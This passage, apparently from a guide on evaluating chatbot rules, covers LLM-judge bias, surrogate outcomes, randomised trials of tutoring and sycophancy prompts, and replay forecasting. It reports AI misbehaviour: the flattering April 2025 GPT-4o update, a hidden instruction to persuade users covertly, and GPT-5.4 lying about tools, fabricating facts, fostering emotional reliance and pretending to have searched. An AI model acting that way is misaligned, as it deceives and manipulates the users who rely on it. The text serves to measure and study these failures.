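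Measuring all the levels in one experiment can show where a rule fails. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports a randomised trial of a chatbot that helps people reflect. The trial separately measures whether the chatbot followed its system prompt, whether it was sycophantic and whether sycophancy harmed the outcomes the chatbot was meant to improve.

### When the judge's error depends on the rule

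An LLM judge can score far more conversations than people have time to read, but it makes systematic errors. It may favour longer replies, the reply it sees first, or text in its own style. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) found that stronger judges were still biased, but less so. Swapping the order of two replies changed the verdict in 32 per cent of cases for the weakest judge and in 12 to 15 per cent for stronger ones. Judges tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a majority vote among several of them helps.

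If a judge overrates every reply by 5 points, the error cancels when we compare replies with and without the rule. An error that differs between the two groups does not cancel, and behavioural rules can cause one because they often change the style that the judge scores. In the study of young carers, the judge, GLM 5.2, had also written the conversations used to train the fine-tuned version, so it may have favoured its own style in that version's replies. A second judge preferred each version in 14 of the 54 pairs, but in the other 26 its verdict depended on which version came first.

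Suppose a judge scores a tutor's replies from 0 to 100 for how well they explain, and the true score is what careful human raters would give. The judge gives extra points for the friendly questions that come with the hints rule, so it overrates replies by 8 points with the rule and by 2 without it.

| | Rule on | Rule off | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's average score | 72 | 62 | +10 |
| Average overrating | 8 | 2 | +6 |
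| True average score | 64 | 60 | +4 |

In general, if τ is the true effect and b₁ and b₀ are the judge's average overrating with and without the rule,

reported effect = τ + (b₁ − b₀) = 4 + (8 − 2) = 10.

Judging more replies makes the estimate more precise but leaves it at 10, just as adding pupils did in the comparison of schools. In Frauen and colleagues' terms, the true effect is not identifiable from the judge's scores alone, because a true effect of 10 and a judge with equal errors in both arms would also produce the same data.

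A judge whose scores are right on average can still get the difference between two groups wrong. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) works through the algebra for language models used in place of survey participants. If the model scores one group 3 points too high and an equally large group 3 points too low, its average error is zero, but the estimated difference between the groups is off by 6 points.

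The judge's error can also reverse the sign of the measured effect. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (Schultzberg, 2026) gives an example with pass-or-fail verdicts. A change raises the true share of good replies from 63 to 65 per cent. The judge wrongly passes 5 per cent of bad replies with or without the change, but it passes 90 per cent of good replies without the change and only 87 per cent with it. It therefore passes 0.90 × 63 + 0.05 × 37 = 58.55 per cent of all replies without the change and 0.87 × 65 + 0.05 × 35 = 58.30 per cent with it, so a real gain of 2 percentage points is measured as a loss of 0.25.

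*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows LLM judges reversing a comparison in real data, though between two models rather than two rules. On a set of biology questions with known answers, Gemma 3 was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. Two LLM judges rated it 12.7 and 11.5 points less accurate, and both margins of error excluded zero.

### Correcting the judge with human labels

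The remedy is to have people score a random sample of the same replies, estimate the judge's error from that sample and subtract it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed this into a general method. For one arm, the corrected average is

μ̂ = (1/N) Σ f(x̃ⱼ) − (1/n) Σ [f(xᵢ) − yᵢ].

Here f is the judge's score and y is the human score. The first sum covers N replies that only the judge has scored. The second covers n replies that both the judge and a human have scored, and its average estimates how much the judge overrates replies.

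For the tutor, an evaluator could take 5,200 replies from each arm, have both people and the judge score a random 200 of them, and have the judge alone score the other 5,000. If the judge overrates replies in the random samples by an average of 8 with the rule and 2 without it, the corrected averages are 72 − 8 = 64 and 62 − 2 = 60, so the rule's estimated effect is +4.

The 95 per cent margin of error for one arm is

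1.96 × √(σ²_d/n + σ²_f/N),

where σ_d is the standard deviation of the gap between judge and human scores, and σ_f is that of the judge's scores. If these are 10 and 15, the variance in each arm is 100/200 + 225/5,000 = 0.545. Adding the two arms gives a margin of 1.96 × √1.09, or about 2.0 points, for the effect. Using only the 400 human scores, with a standard deviation of 15, would give a margin of 2.9. The correction removes the bias however poor the judge is, but a poor judge saves little human work because the gaps vary so much.

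The evaluator has to estimate the judge's error separately in each arm. Pooling all 400 human-scored replies would give an average overrating of 5, and subtracting 5 from both arms would leave the difference at +10. *PPI is the Difference Estimator* (Mozer, 2026) proves that adding human labels does not shrink the bias from pooling. It also shows that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s. They have worked out how to divide a labelling budget, and people should score more replies in the arm where the judge's errors vary more.

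Human labels collected before the rule existed are no substitute for labels on replies written under it. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) shows that using human labels to correct a judge's scores gives a biased result when the labelled replies come from a different model than the one under evaluation, unless the judge's average error is the same for both models. The same reasoning applies when the labelled replies were written under an older rule.

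Even separate corrections can give unreliable estimates. In Fiedler's biology comparison, a correction that assumed the same judge accuracy for both models made the estimates worse, at −33.0 and −21.8 points. The same formula with a separate correction for each model gave margins of error too wide to be useful. A refined form of prediction-powered inference, also with separate corrections, got the direction right but estimated the lead at 13 to 15 points, when it was actually 4.8. The judges could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones, and Fiedler advises serious doubt about any estimate when a judge is that poor.

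Prediction-powered inference also corrects the judge's scores only towards the human scores. If teachers who read transcripts cannot tell which pupils will pass a test two weeks later, the corrected scores will not predict this either.

### Surrogate outcomes

Evaluators often cannot wait for the outcome they care about, so they use an earlier or less expensive measure that is supposed to predict it. Medical researchers call this a surrogate outcome. A drug trial may measure blood pressure instead of strokes, and a tutoring company may measure practice time instead of learning.

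A good correlation is not enough. In the surrogate paradox, a rule raises the surrogate, a higher surrogate goes with a better outcome, and yet the rule makes the outcome worse. Take an invented rule, "praise every attempt", and suppose that

test score = 40 + 0.1 × minutes of practice − 5 if the rule is on.

Without the rule, pupils practise for 100 minutes on average and score 50. With praise, they practise for 130 minutes but stop checking their mistakes, which lowers their scores by 5 points. Their average score is 40 + 13 − 5 = 48. Practice time looks like an excellent surrogate because pupils who practise more score higher in both arms, but it does not reflect the harm from unchecked mistakes. The paradox can also arise if extra practice does not raise scores. Keen pupils may both practise more and score higher, while the others may gain nothing from practising longer. Even a small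 harm would then make the total effect negative.

An evaluator needs to know whether rules that improved the surrogate in the past also improved the outcome. Schultzberg, who works at Spotify, calls this relationship trial-level surrogacy and proves that it can hold without a link between surrogate and outcome among individual users, and vice versa. To check it, a developer has to collect many past changes whose effects were estimated both in an offline evaluation (a test on stored or prepared tasks, without live users) and in an A/B test, which randomly gives some live users the new version.

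In Schultzberg's main example, the effects on the evaluation score explain 60 per cent of the variation in the effects on users, but noise in the estimates makes this look like only 24 per cent. Even if the developer knew the true relationship, a change would have to raise the evaluation score by 2.94 points for the risk that it doesn't benefit users to fall to 10 per cent. Using the evaluation alone, the developer could launch 14 per cent of changes and reject 6 per cent. The other 80 per cent would still need an A/B test.

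Schultzberg then tried the method on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. An LLM judge rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was clicks. After correction for noise, the effects on the ratings explained about 2 per cent of the variation in the effects on clicks, so the method sent every headline to an A/B test. The weak link is not very surprising, because clarity and clicks are different constructs, and precise measurement could not make up for that difference.

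A surrogate that works today may also stop working. If a developer launches high-scoring changes without testing them on users, nobody will notice when evaluation scores stop predicting user outcomes. Schultzberg therefore recommends picking some of those changes at random and running the A/B test anyway.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A well-known failure of this kind involved an A/B test. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

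This model update combined several changes to training, including candidate improvements in how the model used feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, which uses reward signals to rate the model's replies and makes highly rated replies more likely. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial individually, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. We therefore can't tell from this episode what effect any single behavioural rule had, or even the thumbs signal alone. The training changes worked against OpenAI's written rules in its Model Spec, which explicitly discourage sycophancy.

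Before the launch, OpenAI ran offline evaluations of maths, coding, chat performance, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations used to approve a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch focused mostly on malicious users. OpenAI also ran a small A/B test, which measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of replies, and usage patterns. The users in the test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the model because users had responded positively.

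People can like agreeable replies that do them no good, so the A/B test may have measured its outcomes correctly and still favoured the wrong model. Randomisation makes the estimated effect on thumbs-up ratings trustworthy, but those ratings still don't measure wellbeing. Thumbs ratings also served as both a reward in training and a measure of success afterwards, and a model trained to earn them would tend to do well on them whether or not it served users better.

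By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Because the two fixes came so close together, it is hard to tell how much of the later improvement in ChatGPT's behaviour came from the new prompt. OpenAI's accounts describe how the model behaved and why that was risky, but include no measurement of how much users' wellbeing changed.

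On May 2, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception, unreliability and personality, using proxy measures or testers' judgement if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It also planned to give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests, and let volunteers try some models before launch. Its earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is probably a better measure of wellbeing than a thumbs-up, although people who come to rely on flattery may stay satisfied with it for a long time.

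## What have randomised experiments on chatbot rules found?

OpenAI's A/B test of the GPT-4o update measured the wrong outcomes, but it had the great strength of assigning users to the new model at random. In the made-up comparison of weak and strong schools, teachers chose who had the hints rule, and this made a helpful rule look harmful. If each pupil had been assigned by coin toss instead, about half the pupils in each kind of school would have had the rule, and the raw difference would have been close to the true 5 points.

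A coin toss also balances the groups on things that nobody recorded, such as how keen the pupils are. Let Z be 1 for pupils who are assigned the rule and 0 for the rest. Because Z depends only on the coin, it is independent of both potential outcomes, so

E[Y | Z = 1] − E[Y | Z = 0] = E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)].

In any one trial, chance may still put more of the keen pupils in one group. The margin of error allows for this and is smaller in larger trials.

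### Messages, users or classrooms

An evaluator can randomly assign a rule to each message, conversation, user or classroom. Randomising by message yields the most data per user, but it suits only outcomes that follow immediately, such as a thumbs-up. If a tutor gives a hint in one message and the answer in the next, it isn't following either rule consistently, and the evaluator can't tell how much each message contributed to a pupil's exam score.

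In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 participants make ten separate decisions each, and randomised for each decision whether the participant first talked to a chatbot and how that chatbot behaved. This produced about 15,100 observations. The design works if one conversation doesn't affect the next decision, and the effects showed no trend over the ten decisions. It is riskier when the effect builds up slowly. In Li and colleagues' study of WhatsApp exercise coaches, each participant used all three versions in turn, and those who began with the most empathetic version were the least likely to drop out. If the first coach affects who stays, it may also affect how people respond to the second.

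Giving each user one version throughout avoids this problem and is the natural choice for outcomes such as loneliness after a month. It can still fail if users influence one another. For example, if half a class has a tutor that gives answers, the other half can copy those answers. Researchers can instead randomise whole classes. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this with about fifty classes at a high school in Turkey in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*.

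Randomising classes has a price. Pupils in one class share a teacher, so their scores tend to be similar, and twenty of them provide less information than twenty pupils from different classes. If each class has m pupils and ρ is the share of the variation in scores that lies between classes, the variance of the estimated effect grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

With 50 classes of 20 and ρ = 0.1, the factor is 2.9. The 1,000 pupils provide only as much information as about 345 independent ones, and the margin of error is 1.7 times as wide as a formula for independent pupils would give. Bastani and colleagues used clustered standard errors, which account for the similarity within classes.

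### Keeping the groups as chance made them

In five class sessions of the Turkish trial, pupils did not get their assigned tutor, for reasons such as laptops arriving late. Bastani and colleagues still counted those pupils in their assigned groups, which gives the intention-to-treat effect. If laptops tended to arrive late in badly organised classes, leaving those classes out would have made their groups' results look better than they were. In this trial, an analysis without the five sessions led to the same conclusions.

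Missing results can also make randomised groups less comparable. In *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) randomised 233 students in Beijing dormitories to different weekly messages about saving energy. They excluded 64 of them from the electricity analysis because too many of their meter readings were missing or implausible. The exclusion rates were similar across the groups, which makes bias less likely but doesn't rule it out, since people in one group may leave because they are bored and people in another because they have stopped trying to save.

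Researchers can also mislead themselves by choosing what to report after seeing the results. To guard against this, they can preregister a study by publishing their hypotheses, outcomes and planned analysis before they have the data. Conlon and Schwardmann preregistered their trial and took all thirty of its tasks from an earlier study by other researchers. If talking to the chatbot had made no difference, about three of the thirty tasks would have shown an effect at the 10 per cent significance level by chance. The chatbot drew people with opposite leanings closer together in ten tasks and pushed them further apart in one, which asked what they would pay for two bags of coffee. Reporting only the coffee task would have given the reverse of the overall result.

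### How many people does a trial need?

For an outcome that either happens to a user or doesn't, a common rule of thumb for the number of users in each of two groups is

n = 16p(1 − p)/δ²,

where p is the share of users affected without the rule and δ is the smallest change in that share that the trial should be able to detect. The 16 comes from two conventions. If the rule does nothing, the trial should report an effect only 5 per cent of the time, and if the rule changes the share by δ, the trial should detect this 80 per cent of the time. These give 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² = 15.7, which people round up.

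Suppose a harm affects 1 in 1,000 users, and a developer hopes that a new rule will reduce it by 20 per cent. Then p = 0.001 and δ = 0.0002, so

n = 16 × 0.001 × 0.999 / 0.0002² ≈ 400,000

per group, or 800,000 users altogether. Even then, the result depends on about 400 harmed users in one group and 320 in the other. With 1,500 users per group, the developer could expect 1.5 cases without the rule and 1.2 with it, which is no basis for a conclusion. Detecting a 10 per cent fall would take four times as many users as a 20 per cent fall, or about 1.6 million per group. University researchers can't recruit on this scale, but large developers can. ChatGPT had reached a billion weekly users by 2026, and 800,000 is 0.08 per cent of them.

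Outcomes that vary for everyone, such as test scores, need much smaller samples. The formula becomes n = 16σ²/δ², where σ is the standard deviation (SD) and δ is the difference to be detected, so detecting a difference of 0.2 SD takes 400 people per group. If last year's marks explain half the variation in this year's, adjusting for them halves the number of pupils needed. Randomising whole classes rather than individual pupils multiplies the number by the factor for similarity within classes.

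Rules that seldom apply need larger trials. If only a tenth of users ever chat long enough for a chatbot to suggest a break, the rule's average effect over all users is a tenth of its effect on those users, and the trial needs a hundred times as many people as it would if everyone chatted that long. It is better to record when each user in either group first reaches the cut-off, and to compare only the users who reach it, from that moment on. This comparison is still fair because the rule can't have influenced anything before it first applied, and the trial then needs only ten times as many people.

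### Hints and exam scores in a Turkish high school

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2025) reports the best-known test of something like the hints rule. The trial took place in autumn 2023 with nearly 1,000 pupils in grades 9 to 11. The school assigns pupils to its ordinary classes at random, and the researchers then randomly assigned those classes to one of three conditions, as far as the timetable and the supply of laptops allowed. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another also had GPT Base, a plain chat tutor built on GPT-4, and the third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model and interface with a different prompt.

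Each class had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15 per cent of the term's maths curriculum. A teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils solved practice problems with the help given to their group, and then they took an exam with no books or laptops. Every exam problem closely matched a practice problem. Independent graders marked the work, and both the practice and the exam counted towards pupils' grades, so everyone had a reason to try. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

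| | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Average with textbooks and notes | 0.284 | 0.321 |
| Effect of GPT Base | +0.137 (+48%) | −0.054 (−17%) |
| Effect of GPT Tutor | +0.361 (+127%) | −0.004 (−1%) |

The exam showed that pupils with GPT Base learned less than those who had no AI, although the practice scores alone would have suggested that both tutors helped pupils learn. Pupils' own impressions were also unreliable. Those with GPT Base did not think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better on the exam than they had.

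The exam estimates are imprecise. Based on the clustered standard errors, the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT Base runs from a 3 per cent loss to a 30 per cent loss. For GPT Tutor, it runs from a 9 per cent loss to a 7 per cent gain, so the trial doesn't rule out that GPT Tutor did harm.

A direct comparison of the two tutors is the most relevant one for choosing between their prompts. GPT Tutor's pupils scored 0.050 higher on the exam than the other tutor's pupils. If we treat the two estimates as independent, the margin of error is also about 0.050, so the advantage could be anywhere from nothing to 0.10. The real margin is probably somewhat narrower because both estimates compare pupils with the same textbook group.

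This comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the hints rule, because the prompts differed in several ways. GPT Tutor's prompt included instructions to give hints and never the full solution, but also to encourage pupils and ask for their work before helping. It also contained the correct solution to each problem and teachers' notes on common mistakes. GPT Base's prompt contained only the problem and general instructions, including "Please follow the student's instructions carefully", so the model would usually give the answer to a pupil who asked for it.

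When the researchers put that question to GPT Base ten times for each of 57 practice problems, it answered correctly only 51 per cent of the time. Much of GPT Tutor's advantage in practice scores may therefore come from having the solutions, and Bastani and colleagues take the gap as evidence for the value of the teachers' material.

If GPT Base had harmed learning by teaching faulty methods, pupils should have done worst on exam problems whose practice versions it tended to get wrong through bad reasoning. Those errors lowered practice scores, but the researchers found no sign that they lowered exam scores. Pupils also mostly just asked GPT Base for the answer. Both findings suggest that pupils copied answers without learning from them, which is what a hints rule is meant to prevent. This evidence is weaker than the main result because nobody randomised which problems GPT Base got wrong.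 A trial that randomised the hints rule and the teachers' material separately would be a cleaner test.

A later trial by members of the same team came closer to testing a single rule. Knowledge at Wharton's *When Does AI Assistance Undermine Learning* describes an AI tutor they built for chess clubs. Learners who could get its help whenever they liked improved by 30 per cent, while those who got help only when the system offered it improved by 64 per cent.

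Results elsewhere vary widely. The review *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026) covers one trial in which neither unrestricted AI (+0.04 SD) nor guided AI (−0.12 SD) significantly changed scores on an exam taken without AI. In another, 95 undergraduates studied construction engineering. Guided use of AI raised scores by 0.86 SD compared with lecture slides alone, while unguided use raised them by 0.09 SD. But the guidance in that trial was a structured framework for prompting the AI, not a rule that makes the AI withhold answers.

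Chance can strongly affect the results of small trials. In *Beyond Access* (2026), undergraduates in the guided group scored 14 points higher on a statistics final than those with unrestricted access, with a 95 per cent range from −1 to 29. The paper also describes its groups as "behavior-defined". To the extent that students were grouped by how they used the AI rather than by their assigned group, randomisation no longer protects the comparison from other differences between the students.

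### Two trials of sycophancy

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States to test whether flattery makes people less willing to mend a quarrel. In two experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute adapted from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people chatted with GPT-4o for eight rounds about a conflict from their own lives.

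In the live chats, the system prompt determined whether GPT-4o's responses supported the user. According to Cheng and colleagues' 2025 preprint of the same title, one version instructed the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable".

Afterwards, participants rated on a seven-point scale how far they had been in the right and how willing they were to apologise, make amends or change. In the live chats, those with the flattering model rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. In the imagined disputes, willingness to repair the relationship fell by 28 and 21 per cent. When participants were asked to write to the other person, 75 per cent of those with the critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per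 cent of those with the flattering one. Participants still rated the flattering replies as better and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to the flattering model.

Randomisation makes it credible that the prompts caused these differences. It is harder to tell whether flattery made the outcome worse in the live chats than in the imagined disputes. In the imagined disputes, a crowd had already decided that the writer was at fault, so an apology was arguably due. In the live chats, people described their own ambiguous conflicts and nobody judged who was to blame, yet the critical model expressed disapproval to everyone. Some of the participants it persuaded may have had nothing to apologise for.

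Conlon and Schwardmann tested how a chatbot's sycophancy affects people's decisions. Their thirty tasks included dividing money with a stranger, investing, estimating a tax bill and rating a public policy. Participants read about a task and said which way they were leaning. They then made their choice, either at once or after talking with a chatbot for about three minutes. The baseline chatbot's prompt imitated the style of products such as ChatGPT. The "More Sycophantic" prompt added only an instruction to help people feel confident in the way they were leaning.

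The researchers checked that the models complied. The baseline chatbot was already somewhat sycophantic, since 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning. The share rose to 77 per cent with the added instruction.

The outcome measured was the gap between the average choices of people who leaned in opposite directions. If flattery hardens people's views, a chat should widen the gap.

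| | Gap in final choices (SD) | Change from no chat |
|---|---|---|
| No chat | 1.03 | |
| Baseline chatbot | 0.81 | −0.22 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 1.00 | −0.03 |

The baseline chatbot narrowed the gap between the two groups, even though it mostly took the user's side. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, and 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap. However, the survey had just drawn their attention to sycophancy, which may have influenced their answers. The added instruction removed nearly all of the benefit, leaving a gap that was not significantly different from the gap without any chat.

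Trials by Cheng and colleagues and by Conlon and Schwardmann both found that people who talked to the more sycophantic of two chatbots stuck more closely to their original position. The results can seem to conflict because Conlon and Schwardmann also compared sycophantic AI with no chat, and found that it softened people's positions. Cheng and colleagues had no group without a chat.

Cheng and colleagues' less sycophantic chatbot was also unusual because it disapproved of whatever the user had done. Conlon and Schwardmann's baseline was an ordinary, mildly flattering assistant. Cheng and colleagues checked that their flattering model endorsed users' actions about as often as commercial models do, so it may be more like that baseline than like the "More Sycophantic" version. Conlon and Schwardmann found that version more sycophantic than any of the 102 other models they tested. An ordinary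 chatbot could well leave people more flexible than no chatbot would, but less flexible than one that tells them they are wrong.

Without a group that talked to neither model, we can't tell whether either one made people more or less willing to repair the conflict than they would otherwise have been. In the live chats, willingness averaged about 5 with the critical model and 4.5 with the flattering one. Both models increased willingness if people who had talked to neither would have averaged 4.2, but both reduced it if those people would have averaged 5.3. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a neutral baseline, and report that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. A group that had no conversation would have avoided that problem.

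The different comparison models may also explain why users liked sycophancy in one trial but not the other. In the first, people preferred a flattering model to one that condemned them. In the second, the alternative was already mildly flattering, and people found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable.

The studies also measured different outcomes. Cheng and colleagues asked people what they intended to do about a quarrel, while Conlon and Schwardmann recorded actual choices, most with real money at stake. In many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks, a chatbot can supply a relevant fact or do a sum, and the baseline version improved accuracy by 0.12 SD on tasks with a correct answer. Facts like these seldom settle who should apologise, which might explain why the studies' results differed. But the chatbot's effect did not differ significantly between objective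 and subjective tasks, or between moral and other tasks, which counts against this explanation. The question remains open because none of the thirty tasks asked people to judge their own behaviour in a quarrel. Repeating the live chats with an ordinary chatbot and a group that doesn't chat would answer it.

### From paid conversations to ordinary use

In both sycophancy trials, researchers paid people to have the kind of conversation that the prompt was designed to influence. In a real product, a rule affects a conversation only if the relevant subject comes up.

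For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chat assistant and randomly assigned 3,160 people who had already used it for four weeks to two groups. In one group, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the topic fitted naturally into a conversation. The other group used the same assistant without the instruction. At the end of the eight weeks, some of them also had a single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to change their mind.

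The open conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, compared with 0.034 (95 per cent range zero to 0.069) for eight weeks of the hidden instruction. Much of the difference arose because basic income rarely came up. After five weeks, only a third of the people in the hidden-instruction group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics for every group, which raised the share to 60 per cent by the end.

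The intention-to-treat effect of 0.034 SD is an average that includes the 40 per cent of people who never saw the topic. If the instruction had no effect on them, its average effect on the rest was 0.034/0.6 = 0.057 SD. That is still only about a sixth of the effect of the open conversation, so lack of exposure can't fully explain the difference. The assistant was supposed to raise the subject only in passing and at most once in a relevant session, which is a much weaker treatment than a conversation devoted to it.

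A weak prompt is an unlikely explanation. In a side experiment, Velez and colleagues used a similar instruction to present social media favourably and paid people to discuss that subject, and opinions moved by 0.168 SD. A developer who tests a rule only in conversations that trigger it could therefore greatly overestimate its effect across all users, whether the rule is protective or manipulative.

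*Taming toxic talk* (Foote, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour rather than opinions. The researchers worked with the moderators of seven large Reddit communities to invite users whose comments the moderators had removed as toxic. About 12 per cent responded, and 893 people joined the trial. Five groups each talked to a chatbot with a different prompt, for example to tell stories, to appeal to the community's norms or to encourage self-reflection. A sixth group had no chat. The researchers then tracked how toxic the participants' posts were over the following month.

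The prompts influenced the conversations. Overall, 21 per cent of participants reflected on their behaviour to some extent and 21 per cent showed some hostility. Depending on the prompt, the share who reflected rose as high as 38 per cent and the share who were hostile fell as low as 11 per cent. Many participants seemed sincere, and some expressed remorse. None of the five chatbots significantly changed what people posted afterwards, but an evaluator who had scored only the transcripts would probably have rated one of them best.

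The trial could have missed a modest benefit. If the six groups were about equal, each had roughly 150 people, and by the rule of thumb a comparison between two of them could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.33 SD or more. The result is therefore good evidence only against a large effect of any one style. The participants were also the minority who had accepted the invitation. Foote and colleagues found that those who had been more hostile in the past were less likely to have a constructive conversation, so the constructive conversations may have been mainly with people who were unlikely to offend again anyway.

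The Beijing dormitory trial did find a change in behaviour. For five weeks, a chatbot sent each student a weekly report on their electricity and hot water use. One group got the report as text behind a link, another got it as an image in the chat, and a third got the image with suggestions that a language model had tailored to the student's habits and past use. Li and colleagues measured the outcome with dormitory meters and shower bills, which a chatbot's pleasant tone is less likely to affect than questionnaire answers. They enrolled at most one student per room, and assigned friends who signed up together to the same group so that they would not compare different messages.

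Students with the tailored suggestions used 0.56 kWh less electricity per room per day than those with the text report, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). Their hot water use also seemed to fall, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.087). The 0.56 kWh difference combines the effects of the suggestions and the image format. Comparing these students with the group that got only the image isolates the effect of the suggestions. The image made no clear difference by itself, so the suggestions probably account for most of the reduction in electricity use.

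## What can replaying past conversations show?

A randomised trial takes weeks and tries out an unproven rule on real people. Replay avoids both problems by reusing conversations that have already happened. To test the hints rule this way, an evaluator would:

1. draw a random sample of stored conversations with the tutor;
2. cut each one off after a pupil's message, which removes the tutor's reply and everything that followed;
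3. have the model write a new reply with the rule in its system prompt, and another without it;
4. score both replies in the same way and average the differences.

Each conversation appears once with the rule and once without it, so it serves as its own comparison. Differences between pupils or schools, even unrecorded ones, therefore can't distort the result as they did in the made-up comparison of weak and strong schools.

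Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose reply scores have a standard deviation of 15, and the scores of two replies to the same conversation have a correlation of 0.6, since some questions are easier to answer well than others. With 1,000 conversations, the margin of error for the difference is 1.96 × √(2 × 15² × 0.4 / 1,000), or about 0.8 points. With 1,000 separate conversations in each group, the margin would be 1.3 points.

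Using the stored reply as the "without" version saves money but can distort the comparison. An older model may have written that reply, or the same model may have had different tools, and the comparison would then include the effects of those changes too.

Replay can't show how a pupil would have reacted to a different reply. Suppose a pupil asked for ¾ + ⅙, was told 11/12 and wrote "thanks, next one". With the rule on, the tutor would have offered a hint about common denominators instead. The pupil might then have tried it, asked again or closed the app, and the stored "thanks" can't tell us which. Replay therefore measures the model's replies, but not what pupils do next or how they score two weeks later.

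Even as a measure of the model's behaviour, replay covers only the conversations that people had under the old rule. Let D₀ be those conversations and D₁ the ones they would have under the new rule, and let s₁ and s₀ be the average scores of replies with and without it. The difference that a developer would see in live use is

E_D₁[s₁] − E_D₀[s₀] = (E_D₀[s₁] − E_D₀[s₀]) + (E_D₁[s₁] − E_D₀[s₁]).

Replay estimates the first bracket. It misses the second, which is the effect of the change in conversations. For example, when both versions answer old conversations, the tutor might reveal the answer in 70 per cent of replies without the rule and 10 per cent with it. Once the rule is live, pupils start to beg, and the tutor reveals the answer in 18 per cent of replies. Replay would show a fall of 60 percentage points, but the real fall would be 70 − 18 = 52.

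### OpenAI's Deployment Simulation

The largest published test of replay comes from OpenAI, which uses it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. They removed identifying details, had a new model write the next reply, and used an LLM judge to check the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the model's release, they ran the same judge on its real conversations to check the forecasts.

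The main test was on GPT-5.4. The researchers registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered their final forecasts on April 20, after the release. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until April 21. The rates below are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
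| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the threefold rise in lying about tools almost exactly. But its forecast was 21 times too low for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. It also failed to predict the rise in emotional reliance, which would matter to anyone testing a rule meant to protect wellbeing.

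OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast across several models was off by a factor of 1.5. Forecasts can come close even without replay, because many rates barely change from one model to the next. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 gave a better forecast than replay in 9 of the 20 categories, and replay's average score was no better. Replay was more useful when behaviour changed a lot. Among rates of disallowed content that rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it correctly predicted the direction in 12 of 13 cases across three releases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in 7.

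To find the source of the errors, Williams and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. The model and the conversations were the same as in live use, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulation. The simulation accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers suspect that the main cause was a difference between its software and the live product's, which they have since fixed. With a perfect simulation, the change in conversations between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 would have caused errors of at most about a factor of 2.5.

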